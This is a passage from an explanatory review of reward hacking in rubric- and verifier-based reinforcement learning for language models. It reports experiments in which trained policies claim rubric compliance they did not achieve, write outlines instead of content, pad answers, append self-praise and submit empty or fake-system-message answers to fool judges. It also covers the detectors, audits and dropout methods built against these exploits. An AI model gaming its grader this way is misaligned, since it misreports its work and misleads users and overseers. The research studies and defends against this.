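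Three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then graded the policy's answers against the same rubrics. They come from different developers, which reduces the influence of any one model's tendencies. The graders aren't fully separate from the training verifiers, because OpenAI made GPT-5.4 and both verifiers.

Every 25 steps, the researchers listed the criteria that the training verifier had newly credited. The *exploitation rate* is the weighted share of these criteria that all three judges rejected. If the verifier newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and all three judges reject four of them, the rate is 40%. The measure is conservative because a credit doesn't count as false if even one judge accepts it.

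| Training verifier | Domain | Agreement with the judges before training | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

The rate alone doesn't prove that the policy learned to exploit the verifier. A verifier that makes random mistakes will newly credit some unmet criteria even if the policy hasn't changed, and those mistakes make up a larger share of new credits once real improvement slows. The rewards are better evidence. With the weak verifier, the training reward kept rising in both domains while the three judges' score levelled off. In medicine, the judges' score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. With the strong verifier,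 the training reward and the judges' score rose together.

Results on HealthBench were similar. The medical model trained with the weak verifier scored 0.214 at the start and 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277. The one trained with the strong verifier reached 0.319 and stayed close to it. The model trained with the weak verifier still finished above its starting score, so that verifier's reward contained some useful information. Exploitation rates for larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

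Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 false credits into three groups. The bicarbonate question can illustrate each:

- *Half-met compound criteria* (36.0%). The verifier credits the calculation although the answer never gives the safer dose.
- *Implicit content counted as explicit* (34.6%). The answer recommends 150 mEq, and the verifier assumes that it has also explained why.
- *Loose matches* (29.4%). The answer discusses acidity in general, and the verifier credits it with interpreting this patient's base deficit.

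GPT-5.4 described the cause of each false credit and a smaller model sorted the descriptions, so the percentages are approximate. The weak verifier gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the causes occurred in nearly the same proportions, so the same things are evidently hard for both.

All three mistakes raise the scores of answers that touch on many topics without finishing any. Over training, answers in medicine became 4.1 times as long with the weak verifier and 2.8 times as long with the strong one. This fits the idea that a looser verifier rewards coverage more, though the growth under the strong verifier needs another explanation.

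### Faults the rubric leaves out

Even a perfectly accurate verifier can reward a worse answer if the rubric doesn't cover that answer's flaws. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the strong verifier against the same model before that training. The three frontier judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they compared the answers without it. The table shows their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

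| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is the balance of the rubrics. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of layout, and only 8.6% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. Training raised the share of the first kind that the model met from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the share of the second kind fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, which are easy to add to any medical answer whether or not the patient needs them, improved most, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

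Some of the criteria dictate form. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes a rubric from the same collection for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a common elbow injury. A sentence or two would answer the question, but the rubric has 16 criteria. Some of them require a separate section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and two synonyms for the injury, each used at least twice. Another requires a brief, direct statement of the age range. A policy can satisfy all of these by writing one short sentence and then several sections that the reader doesn't need.

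After training, the model's answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more false claims, which seems to be mostly because they contained more claims altogether. When the model met more of the content criteria on a given prompt, it tended to make more false claims, but the proportion of its claims that were false barely changed. Three false statements in a long answer can still be worse for a patient than one in a short answer.

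The comparison calls for caution, partly because the instructions for judging without a rubric weren't neutral. They told the judges to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, and to rate conciseness, among other qualities, before giving an overall score. A judge with simpler instructions might have penalized length less. Also, no doctors compared the answers, and the researchers did only one run for each combination of verifier and domain.

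The size of the loss also depends on the questions. On HealthBench prompts, the same training lowered the overall rating only from 4.64 to 4.41. Mahmoud and colleagues link the weaker effects there to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to things to avoid. But the model never trained on those rubrics, and the judges who gave these ratings didn't read them, so the smaller loss in rated quality must have another cause, most likely the prompts.

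A stronger verifier reduced the damage. In medicine, as judged by GPT-5.4, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak verifier and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak verifier and 0.31 with the strong one. Quality fell in all four runs, which makes a chance result unlikely, but the link to the rubrics' balance is still only a correlation. To test it, researchers would have to change the balance and train again.

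Adding more criteria about faults may not be enough. Gunjal and colleagues trained a model using rubrics with and without pitfall criteria, and it scored 37.2% on a HealthBench subset either way. They suspect the pitfall criteria weren't specific enough to matter, since the writer has to predict how the model will go wrong.

### Answers that claim to satisfy the rubric

*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, October 2026) reported a cruder way to earn a high score. One science prompt asked the model to derive a Boltzmann distribution (the probability of each state of a physical system) under a constraint on how close particles can be. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, one policy described a derivation it hadn't written, claimed that its sections were clearly labelled, and ended with "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge, Qwen3-32B, gave it a full score of 1.000.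 Another policy wrote explicit formulas for the same problem and got 0.648.

The two policies were trained differently before reinforcement learning. The first learned to imitate complete answers from a larger teacher model, which was given the rubric and told to maximise its score. The second learned by *on-policy distillation*. It wrote its own answers and, at each point, learned to match the next-token probabilities of the teacher, which was again given the rubric.

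A keyword search at step 600 flagged claims of correctness or compliance in 75.2% of the first policy's answers and 1.7% of the second's. Wang and colleagues then had Qwen3-32B mark the flagged answers again. They told it to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote supporting text for every content criterion it marked as met. Another check removed credit if the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or merely asked for an answer.

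| Marking of the first policy's answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.830 |
| New instructions, with quotations | 0.422 |
| After the check on the quotations | 0.404 |

The policy's score fell by about half. Almost all of the drop came from the new instructions, and checking the quotations lowered the score by only another 0.018. But the instructions both banned credit for bare claims and required quotations, so a developer can't tell from this result which of the two caused the drop.

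The second policy's score fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. This is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it looks, because only answers flagged by the keyword search were re-marked, and so few were flagged that the average could hardly have moved. In a fairer comparison, GPT-4o-mini applied similar rules to every answer in a held-out set. The models prepared by distillation still did better, scoring 0.735 against 0.682 with 3 billion parameters and 0.829 against 0.815 with 7 billion. The second margin is small, and Mahmoud and colleagues found GPT-4o-mini to be a weak verifier.

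False claims also weaken the reward as a training signal. On 41.2% of prompts at step 600, all eight of the first policy's answers received full marks. In those tied groups, any length penalty or other small term determines which answers GRPO reinforces.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the teacher's answers already contained some claims of compliance, which the student copied and reinforcement learning then amplified. When they used a teacher prompt without the instruction to maximise the score, the resulting policy learned a different shortcut. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it wrote an outline with instructions such as "Discuss the performance implications", and the judge gave it 30 points out of 30. By step 896, a search for such outlines flagged 42.6% of its answers, and stricter marking lowered its average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

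Both shortcuts worked because the judge accepted a mention of the content in place of the content itself. The teacher's prompt seems to have affected which shortcut appeared, as one would expect if reinforcement learning can amplify only what a policy already writes occasionally. Cleaning up the imitation data may therefore just replace one shortcut with another, as long as the judge still rewards them.

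Requiring the judge to quote supporting sentences from the answer is a promising fix, but Wang and colleagues used it to grade finished answers, not as the reward in training. A policy trained against such a judge would learn to write quotable sentences, which could still be false. Some qualities, such as whether an answer stays relevant throughout, can't be shown by quoting a single sentence.

### Over-optimisation and Rubric Dropout

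These results are an example of *over-optimisation*, in which training against an imperfect reward first improves a model and then makes it worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this for learned reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). As they trained a model, its score from the reward model kept rising, while a more trusted "gold" score rose and then fell.

Yang, Guo and colleagues found the same pattern with rubrics. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 mark its answers to benchmark questions outside the training data. On the hardest part of HealthBench, Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept climbing to 72%. On ResearchQA, a set of questions about scientific research, Claude's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. Late in training, the answers were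 mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer hit the length limit.

They propose removing a random share of the criteria, $f$, from the reward at each training step. If $m_k$ is 1 for a criterion that stays and 0 for one that is dropped, and $s_k$ is the judge's verdict, the reward becomes

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}.$$

All 16 answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria so that GRPO can compare their scores. At least three criteria always remain, and the selection changes at every step.

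Dropping criteria at random is meant to make narrow shortcuts unreliable. Suppose two answers each beat the group's average by 1 point before dividing by the standard deviation. One gets the whole point from a single criterion, and the other gets 0.25 from each of four. If half the criteria are dropped at random, both answers keep half their lead on average. But the variance of the lead is $f(1-f)$ times the sum of the squared contributions, which is 0.25 for the first answer and 0.0625 for the second. The narrow answer's signal is much noisier, so training should move towards it less steadily. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

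The table gives Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model, in percent, with the reward on the training prompts for comparison.

| Benchmark | Criteria dropped | Best score | Average, steps 400–600 | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 98.0 |
| HealthBench-Hard | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 97.6 |
| ResearchQA | None | 67.5 | 50.4 | 94.8 |
| ResearchQA | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 95.7 |

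Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. On ResearchQA, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Rates between 30% and 50% worked best, and at 60% the medical score was slightly worse than with no dropout. Roughly the opposite approach, giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers in a group, also did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

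The medical gains may be too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers ran only one setting twice, the 4-billion-parameter medical model with half the criteria dropped. Those two runs averaged 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 for the model trained without dropout. The three-point difference between identical runs is as large as the biggest medical gain in the study. The 7-point gain on ResearchQA is more convincing.

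Many rubrics also contain near-copies of criteria, so a shortcut can survive when one copy is dropped. If three criteria amount to the same requirement and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. *Block Dropout* groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group together, so the requirement disappears 50% of the time. It scored between 0.8 and 2.8 points above ordinary dropout in six comparisons. But in the setting that was repeated, the better ordinary dropout run beat both Block Dropout runs.

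Dropout would probably do little about the claims of compliance that Wang and colleagues found. If a judge accepts the sentence "this answer meets every criterion", it earns credit for whichever criteria remain. A long answer that mentions everything has the same advantage, to a lesser extent.

### Stopping in time

Without dropout, the ResearchQA score peaked at 67.5%, ten points above the late-training average with dropout. A developer who could recognise the peak would do better to stop there than to use dropout. But the training reward keeps rising after the peak, so it can't be used to find it, and regularly grading samples with a stronger judge is expensive.

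Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal. They put the rubric in the policy's own prompt, have it write answers, and measure how probable the same policy finds those answers with the rubric and without it. The *self-internalization gap* is

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x, C)\big],$$

where $x$ is the question, $C$ is the rubric, $y$ is an answer written with the rubric in view, and the log-probabilities are averages per token. The gap is normally negative. It moves towards zero as the policy's ordinary writing comes to resemble what it would write if it could see the rubric.

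In all four main runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the three judges' score. In tests with three policy sizes, stopping when the gap was closest to zero gave a judges' score at most 0.13% below its peak. The method needs no outside judge, but it can't reveal faults that the rubric leaves out, because its target is writing that follows the rubric. With the strong medical verifier, the gap kept improving until training ended, even though judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model.

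The same experiment shows that much of the task is working out what the rubric contains. With the rubric in its prompt, the untrained medical model scored 0.75 with the three judges, about twice the highest score the weak-verifier run reached without it. Many criteria include the required fact, so the model could copy it. A policy that can't see the rubric has to guess the criteria, and it is more likely to meet them if it mentions more things.

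### Refreshing the reward with expert feedback

Another approach is to correct the grader during training whenever it stops being useful. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, train a policy against a weak grader and check samples with an expert. In their first version, they stop training when the expert's scores begin to fall, collect written feedback on fresh outputs, revise the grader and resume. The expert reads the policy's current outputs, so it can object to faults that nobody listed beforehand.

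They tested this on short stories by Qwen3-8B and research plans by Claude Haiku 4.5, not on medical advice. The "expert" was a stronger Claude model. They measured the share of the possible improvement recovered, from 0% for the untrained model to 100% for a model trained directly on the expert's scores. For the stories, direct training raised the expert's score by 39 points out of 100, so recovering 35% means a gain of about 14 points.

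| Grader | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Weak grader, never revised | 8% | 39% |
| Rubric rewritten from expert feedback | Up to 35% | About 35% |
| Grader fine-tuned on expert feedback | About 80%, or 100% with more feedback | 100% |

Rewriting the rubric helped with the stories, but only the first rewrite made much difference. For the research plans, it did no better than leaving the grader alone and stopping training at the right time. Ye and Benton think that changing the prompt does less to correct the grader once the policy has optimised against it. Most of their rubrics were general ones for a whole task, whereas the medical ones are specific to each question. However, rubrics for individual prompts also gave little or no improvement in their tests.

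Fine-tuning, which changes the grader's parameters, worked much better. The grader learned to reproduce the expert's full written assessments; graders trained only on the expert's scores were much less robust. For the stories, the 80% result took up to 20 times fewer expert assessments than direct training, and the 100% result took three times fewer. For the research plans, it took ten times fewer.

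This still takes a lot of expert time if the experts are people. The rubric version for the stories used around 3,000 assessments, 50 times fewer than direct training, so the 80% result implies at least 7,500. At ten minutes each, those would take a doctor 1,250 hours. The experiment also can't show how well the method would satisfy human experts, because a Claude model both gave the feedback and measured success. Training directly on that model's scores eventually made the policy's outputs lose their variety, and Ye and Benton had to choose when to stop training.

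## Planting a known bias in the grader

In the medical and science runs, researchers inferred what the graders had rewarded from what the trained models wrote. A more direct test is to build a chosen preference into the grader, train a policy with it, and see whether the policy's writing shifts toward that preference. If nothing else differs from a run without the preference, the preference must have caused the shift.

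Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test bed for such experiments, which they call CHERRL. Two judges read every answer. The first scores it against the rubric, which gives the clean reward $c$. The second checks only for the planted feature and returns $b = 1$ if it is there and 0 if not. The policy trains on

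$$r = c + \alpha b,$$

with $\alpha = 0.5$ in the main runs. Clean rewards run from 0 to 1, so a mediocre answer worth 0.6 earns 1.1 if it has the feature and beats a very good one worth 0.9 without it. The researchers log the two parts separately, so they can see how much of a rising reward comes from the bonus.

Wang and colleagues trained the policy, Qwen3-4B, with GRPO and used Qwen3.5-27B for both judges. The prompts came from HealthBench or from VerInstruct, a collection of instruction-following tasks. For each collection, they planted four preferences, one per run: certain words (lexical), a fixed layout (format), warm closing phrases (tone) and praise for the answer itself (self-praise).

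### When the policy found each bonus

The researchers dated the start of exploitation to the first step at which the average bonus and the feature's frequency among high-scoring answers both passed their thresholds. They did this with 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common result. An average bonus of 0.10, for example, means a fifth of the answers had the feature.

| Prompts | Planted preference | What the exploiting answers did | Start (step) |
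|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Tone | Ended with a polite or reassuring remark | 68 |
| Medical | Lexical | Ended with a stock invitation to ask more | 91 |
| Instructions | Lexical | Repeated one family of words | 116 |
| Instructions | Format | Used exactly three labelled parts | 301 |
| Medical | Self-praise | Added a note that the answer met the user's needs | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | Added a note that the answer followed the instructions | 478 |
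| Instructions | Tone | No exploitation | – |
| Medical | Format | No exploitation | – |

In six of the eight settings, the policy learned to produce the feature that the planted bias rewarded. After exploitation began, the total reward kept rising while the clean reward levelled off or fell. Wang and colleagues suspect that the other two features were too rare in the kind of task used in those settings for the policy to find them during the run.

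Most of the habits spread quickly once they had started. The stock invitation went from 20% to 60% of medical answers in 18 steps. The three-part layout took 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, probably because it is harder to produce. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B directly for each feature, it produced the layout in 66% of 300 attempts and the other three features in at least 95%.

A larger bonus made the stock invitation spread sooner but had almost no effect on the layout. With bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0, the stock invitation reached 20% of answers at steps 139, 93 and 80, and the layout did so at steps 171, 171 and 169. One reason the size didn't matter more may be that GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the size of a bonus whenever the clean scores in a group tie.

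The table shows how each trained model did on a benchmark for its kind of task, either IFBench, which tests instruction following, or HealthBench.

| Reward in training | IFBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Clean reward only | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| With lexical bonus | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| With format bonus | 27.3 | – |
| With tone bonus | – | 43.2 |
| With self-praise bonus | 23.7 | 36.1 |

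Every planted preference hurt the policy's performance. On instruction following, each one left the policy worse than before training. On medical questions, the lexical and tone runs kept part of the normal gain, but the self-praise run ended well below its starting point. Some of the loss on IFBench may come from notes added at the end of answers, which can themselves break instructions about length or layout.

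A benchmark with a different judge could have hidden the damage. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, the self-praising instruction model scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the model trained on the clean reward alone. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Arena-Hard judge rewards some of the same habits.

These runs are good evidence that a grader's preference can cause a habit in the text, but weaker evidence about how fast this happens with an ordinary judge. The planted bonus is worth half the scale and rewards one feature that a second judge looks for every time, so it is a much clearer signal than the overlapping preferences behind the hacking that arose without a planted bias. The clean reward also comes from a language model. Two of the researchers checked it by scoring answers from 24 training steps, and their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on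 average.

### Finding the start in the training logs

A developer using an ordinary judge can't separate the clean reward from the bonus, so Wang and colleagues built a detector that works from the total scores, along with the prompts, rubrics and answers. The detector is a language model with tools for reading training logs, counting features and running code. It typically compares early answers with late ones, proposes a possible shortcut, counts how often the shortcut appears at various training steps, and then looks more closely around the step where the count starts to rise sharply.

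Across the six runs with exploitation, the best version missed the reference step by 20 steps on average and cost about five cents per run. Its largest error was 82 steps, on the three-part layout, where the reference itself is vague because different thresholds put the start anywhere from step 301 to 443. The same language model inside a general coding agent was off by 33 steps on average. A simpler monitor, which read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, raised no alarm in three of the six runs, with or without access to the scores.

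The accuracy test left out the two runs without exploitation, so the detector's false-alarm rate is unknown. The detector also read the complete logs after training had finished, whereas a developer would want a warning during the run. It could also date the exploitation fairly accurately but misidentify it. In the medical tone run, it was only seven steps late, but it identified the exploit as padding with commentary about the answer instead of the warm closing phrases.

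### Which flaws a policy finds

Self-praise took about 400 steps longer to appear than the stock invitation. Wang and colleagues attribute the delay to how often each feature occurred in good answers before exploitation began. A feature that accompanies good answers gets reinforced along with them, so the policy uses it more. They measure how closely a feature is tied to good answers with an odds ratio, which is the odds of finding it in a good answer divided by the odds of finding it in a poor one. If 20% of good answers and 30% of poor ones contained self-praise, the ratio would be $0.25/0.43$, or about 0.58. The actual ratios for self-praise were 0.53 and 0.57, while those for the tone and lexical features were between 0.91 and 1.09.

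This explanation rests on six runs, and the odds ratio doesn't measure how often the policy writes the feature. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) make that frequency central to their account. They studied flaws in seven existing judges rather than planting a bias. These judges compare a policy's answer to a mathematics problem with the reference answer.

The flaws appear when judges grade answers that contain no mathematics. Lyu and colleagues sorted such answers into 14 types, including bare punctuation, random characters, an unsupported claim to be correct, a fake system message, and the opening words of a solution with nothing after them. They measured how often each judge wrongly accepted each type on 471 problems. The most robust judge accepted each type on at most 0.4% of problems. One of the largest judges, with 35 billion parameters, accepted bare punctuation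 on 85% of problems but rejected nearly everything else.

A false-positive rate describes only the judge. GRPO can reinforce an answer only if the policy writes it, so Lyu and colleagues multiply three numbers:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat p \times \text{FPR}.$$

$N$ is the number of responses per training step (256 in these runs), $\hat p$ is how often the starting policy writes that type of answer, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for that type. Exposure is the expected number of rewarded responses of that type per step. If the policy writes a type 4% of the time and the judge accepts it 10% of the time, the exposure is $256 \times 0.04 \times 0.10 \approx 1$, or about 300 rewarded responses over 300 steps.

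Lyu and colleagues used this sum to decide which further judges to test. In a trial with a judge designed to accept any answer outside the expected box, exploitation had set in after about 300 accepted responses. The threshold was lenient, because no type with an exposure below 1.92 was exploited in the main runs.

Without intervention, the policy was far below that level. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct wrote only 19 empty answers of these types in 174,760 attempts. At that rate, 300 steps would produce about eight rewarded responses, even if a judge accepted every empty answer. The researchers therefore trained the policy to write empty answers by substituting them for some of its fine-tuning examples. Each type made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these percentages between runs so that a type's frequency didn't depend on how readily the judges accepted it.

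Of 33 runs prepared this way, 12 led to exploitation. The type exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12. It had the highest false-positive rate in only six, and was the policy's most frequent type in only two. Another six runs planted two types each, chosen so that one factor would wrongly predict which type would be exploited first. The table shows two of these runs.

| Run | Type of empty answer | Frequency | False-positive rate | Exposure | Exploited first |
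|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Claim of expertise | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Yes, step 60 |
| A | Claim that a proof exists | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | No |
| B | Claim that a proof exists | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Yes, step 60 |
| B | Fake system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | No |

In run A, the judge more readily accepted the claim that a proof exists, but the policy wrote that claim too rarely for it to win. In run B, the same claim won even though the policy wrote fake system messages more often. Exposure correctly predicted the winner in all six runs, and the researchers had recorded their predictions before training. Doubling the exposure also roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation.

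The false-positive rate is still useful. When one exploited type was compared with one unexploited type from the four main judges' runs, the exploited type had the higher false-positive rate 93.7% of the time and the higher exposure 97.4% of the time. A judge that accepts almost no empty answers is safe from these flaws whatever the policy writes. A judge's ordinary accuracy was a much poorer predictor of exploitation. One judge, fine-tuned to verify answers, was more accurate than its base model (97.9% against 93.3%), yet policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and exploited the base model in only one.

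Exploitation happened only on hard problems. The vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the answers to hard problems and nearly two-thirds of those to easy ones. GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group of eight, so an accepted empty answer received about 2.6 times as much advantage on a hard problem, where most of the group failed, as on an easy one. The hard and easy sets also came from different sources, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.

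In two runs, Lyu and colleagues repeated the training with a rule that rejected the type of flaw exploited first. The policy began exploiting another type only 10 and 20 steps later than before. Exposure also predicts only which flaw is exploited first. In six runs, a type that the judge accepted more readily became established after the first, provided the policy was still writing it.

The experiment covers one policy with 1.5 billion parameters, 14 known types of empty answer and runs of 300 steps. Empty answers made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples in the two-type runs and about a quarter in the main runs, which no developer would do on purpose. But a policy that writes proofs doesn't need seeding, because most of its output on hard problems is already flawed. A type of flaw found in 5% of attempts and accepted 43% of the time, the overall rate for Yang and colleagues' smallest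 verifier, would have an exposure of 5.5 at the same batch size. Developers could estimate these numbers in advance by sorting a sample of the policy's wrong proofs by type of flaw and measuring how often the verifier accepts each type.

### Graders that check only part of the answer

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) planted a simpler flaw, in a task where it is clear which answers are right. The policy receives six digits, each 1 or 2, and a rule for replacing each digit with a pair. If 1 becomes 21 and 2 becomes 12, the input 122112 becomes 21 12 12 21 21 12. An answer is correct only if all 12 digits are right, but the verifier checks only the last two. Every prompt also contains a hint whose last pair is right but whose earlier digits contain an error, so copying the hint always produces a wrong answer that passes.

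The researchers first taught Qwen2-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and answers that the verifier rejects. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO with 16 responses in each.

| | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the verifier | 69.5% | 99.4% |
| Correct | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| Share of accepted answers that were wrong | 56.2% | 97.8% |

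The verifier never rejects a correct answer here, so if it accepts a share $p$ of all answers and a share $q$ of the accepted answers are wrong, the share of all answers that are correct is $p(1-q)$. The reward pushes $p$ up but does not depend on $q$. Correctness falls when $q$ rises enough to outweigh the gain from a higher $p$.

Correct answers and copied hints earned the same reward, so the reward alone doesn't explain why copying won. Moya and colleagues work out a simplified case with one possible response of each kind. If $p_G$ is the probability of the correct response and $p_H$ that of the wrong one that passes, then

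$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_H}{p_G} = (1-p)(p_H - p_G).$$

During training, whichever accepted response is already more common increases its lead. Before GRPO, wrong answers that passed made up 39.1% of the model's output and correct ones 30.5%, so copying was more common from the start. The pattern is less regular in real models, because a change that makes one kind of answer more likely can also make another more likely. In a simulation that included this effect, correctness rose throughout when 10% of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, fell throughout when 50% were, and rose and then fell when 30% were.

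Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, ran a similar test in which the missing check affected the form of the text. A 4-billion-parameter policy had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role, and a program can work out exactly which ones determined the decision. One faulty grader checked only whether the features an explanation cited were enough to settle the decision. A sufficient list stays sufficient when extra features are added, so this grader can't detect padding.

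Training raised the faulty grader's score to 0.940 but lowered the exact score from 0.731 to 0.667. Policies trained on the exact score reached 0.871 on average. As the researchers had predicted, the explanations filled with irrelevant features. One from late in training cited eight features when three had decided the outcome. The explanations stayed an ordinary length, so a length check would have missed the problem.

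Arunkumar and colleagues could predict this kind of failure before training by giving the grader explanations of known quality, including padded ones, and seeing which it preferred. They couldn't predict how much harm the failure would do. The amount varied between replications, and they tried to explain why but couldn't.

### What audits can repair

Moya and colleagues also prove a limit on what a developer can learn from the reward. Suppose two versions of a task use the same verifier, which accepts only correct answers in one version but some wrong answers in the other. Training produces the same prompts, answers and verdicts in both, so no method using only this record can be guaranteed to tell the versions apart, or to reduce accepted errors without also losing correct answers.

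The proof is consistent with the success of Wang and colleagues' detector because it assumes that nothing else is known about which answers are correct, whereas the detector is a language model that starts with some information about what a good answer looks like. That information makes it easy to recognise self-praise as irrelevant to a medical question, but helps much less in finding a subtle gap in a mathematical proof.

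An audit supplies the missing information by revealing whether an accepted answer is really correct. Moya and colleagues use audits to correct each training step:

1. They pick accepted answers at random and check them.
2. From the errors they find, they estimate which change to the model's parameters would make accepted errors more common.
3. They remove any part of that change that would alter the overall acceptance rate.
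4. They move the parameters in the opposite direction, in addition to the ordinary GRPO step.

The third step ensures that the correction doesn't simply make the model fail more often. If the acceptance rate stays the same and accepted errors become rarer, correct answers must become more common.

When every accepted answer was audited, the digit model ended at 97.2% correct instead of 2.2%. Auditing a quarter of them gave 95.2% and took about 72 checks per run instead of 293. A simpler version without the third step improved more slowly at first but ended slightly higher, at 98.4% with full auditing and 96.1% with a quarter audited. Most of the benefit evidently comes from the audits rather than the third step.

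The method's guarantee requires that the verifier never rejects a correct answer, that audits are always right and cover every kind of accepted error, and that the correction is strong enough to outweigh the pull of the reward. It also assumes perfectly smooth training, though the method worked in the experiment without it.

Several of these conditions would be hard to meet for proofs. Verifiers reject some correct proofs, and only experts can audit the accepted ones. QED-Nano's policy wrote 1,024 proofs per step. If the grader accepted a tenth of them, experts would have to mark about 26 proofs per step to audit a quarter of those. Developers could audit far fewer, but each error they found would then have to represent many unchecked ones, which makes the correction noisier.

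## Length, lists and goblins in chat assistants

Chat assistants often write long answers with bold phrases and bulleted lists, and open with a cheerful "Sure!" Experiments with planted biases show that a grader's preference can cause such habits. In chat assistants, they probably come in large part from scalar reward models, which pick up preferences that their developers never intended.

### How a reward model learns from pairs

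These models learn from pairs of answers in which a labeller picked the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons, turns the scores $r$ of two answers to a prompt $x$ into a probability that the labeller prefers the first:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

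If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen, and a lead of one point raises an answer's chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' choices as likely as possible. If $y_w$ is the chosen answer in a pair and $y_l$ the rejected one, training maximises the sum of $\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all pairs.

The formula doesn't include the labeller's reasons for choosing an answer. Suppose exactly one answer in each of 100 pairs has a list, and labellers chose that answer 60 times, only because the model that wrote more lists also got more facts right. If the reward model could detect only lists, it would fit these choices best by adding a bonus of $\ln(60/40) \approx 0.41$ to the score of any answer with a list, because $\sigma(0.41) \approx 0.60$. If it could measure accuracy perfectly, it would reward only accuracy and the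 list bonus would be zero. Real reward models fall between these two cases. They detect lists more easily than factual errors, so they give lists part of the credit for choices that were due to accuracy.

During reinforcement learning, the bonus for lists applies to every answer that contains one, including wrong answers. A policy can add a list to almost any answer much more easily than it can correct the answer's facts.

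### The formats that graders preferred

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) documented these preferences in the graders of the time. In nearly 50,000 votes by users of Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two models, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the others 160. When GPT-4 judged answers on the AlpacaEval benchmark, the averages were 325 and 239.

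The two answers came from different models and differed in many other ways, so these gaps don't prove that anyone preferred length for its own sake. To test this, the researchers built controlled pairs by taking answers with a certain feature and removing only that feature. Graders then compared the two versions, with 200 pairs per feature. A grader unaffected by the feature would choose the original about 50% of the time. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each grader chose the original, with ties counted as half.

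| Grader | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | "Sure, …" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 80.5 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
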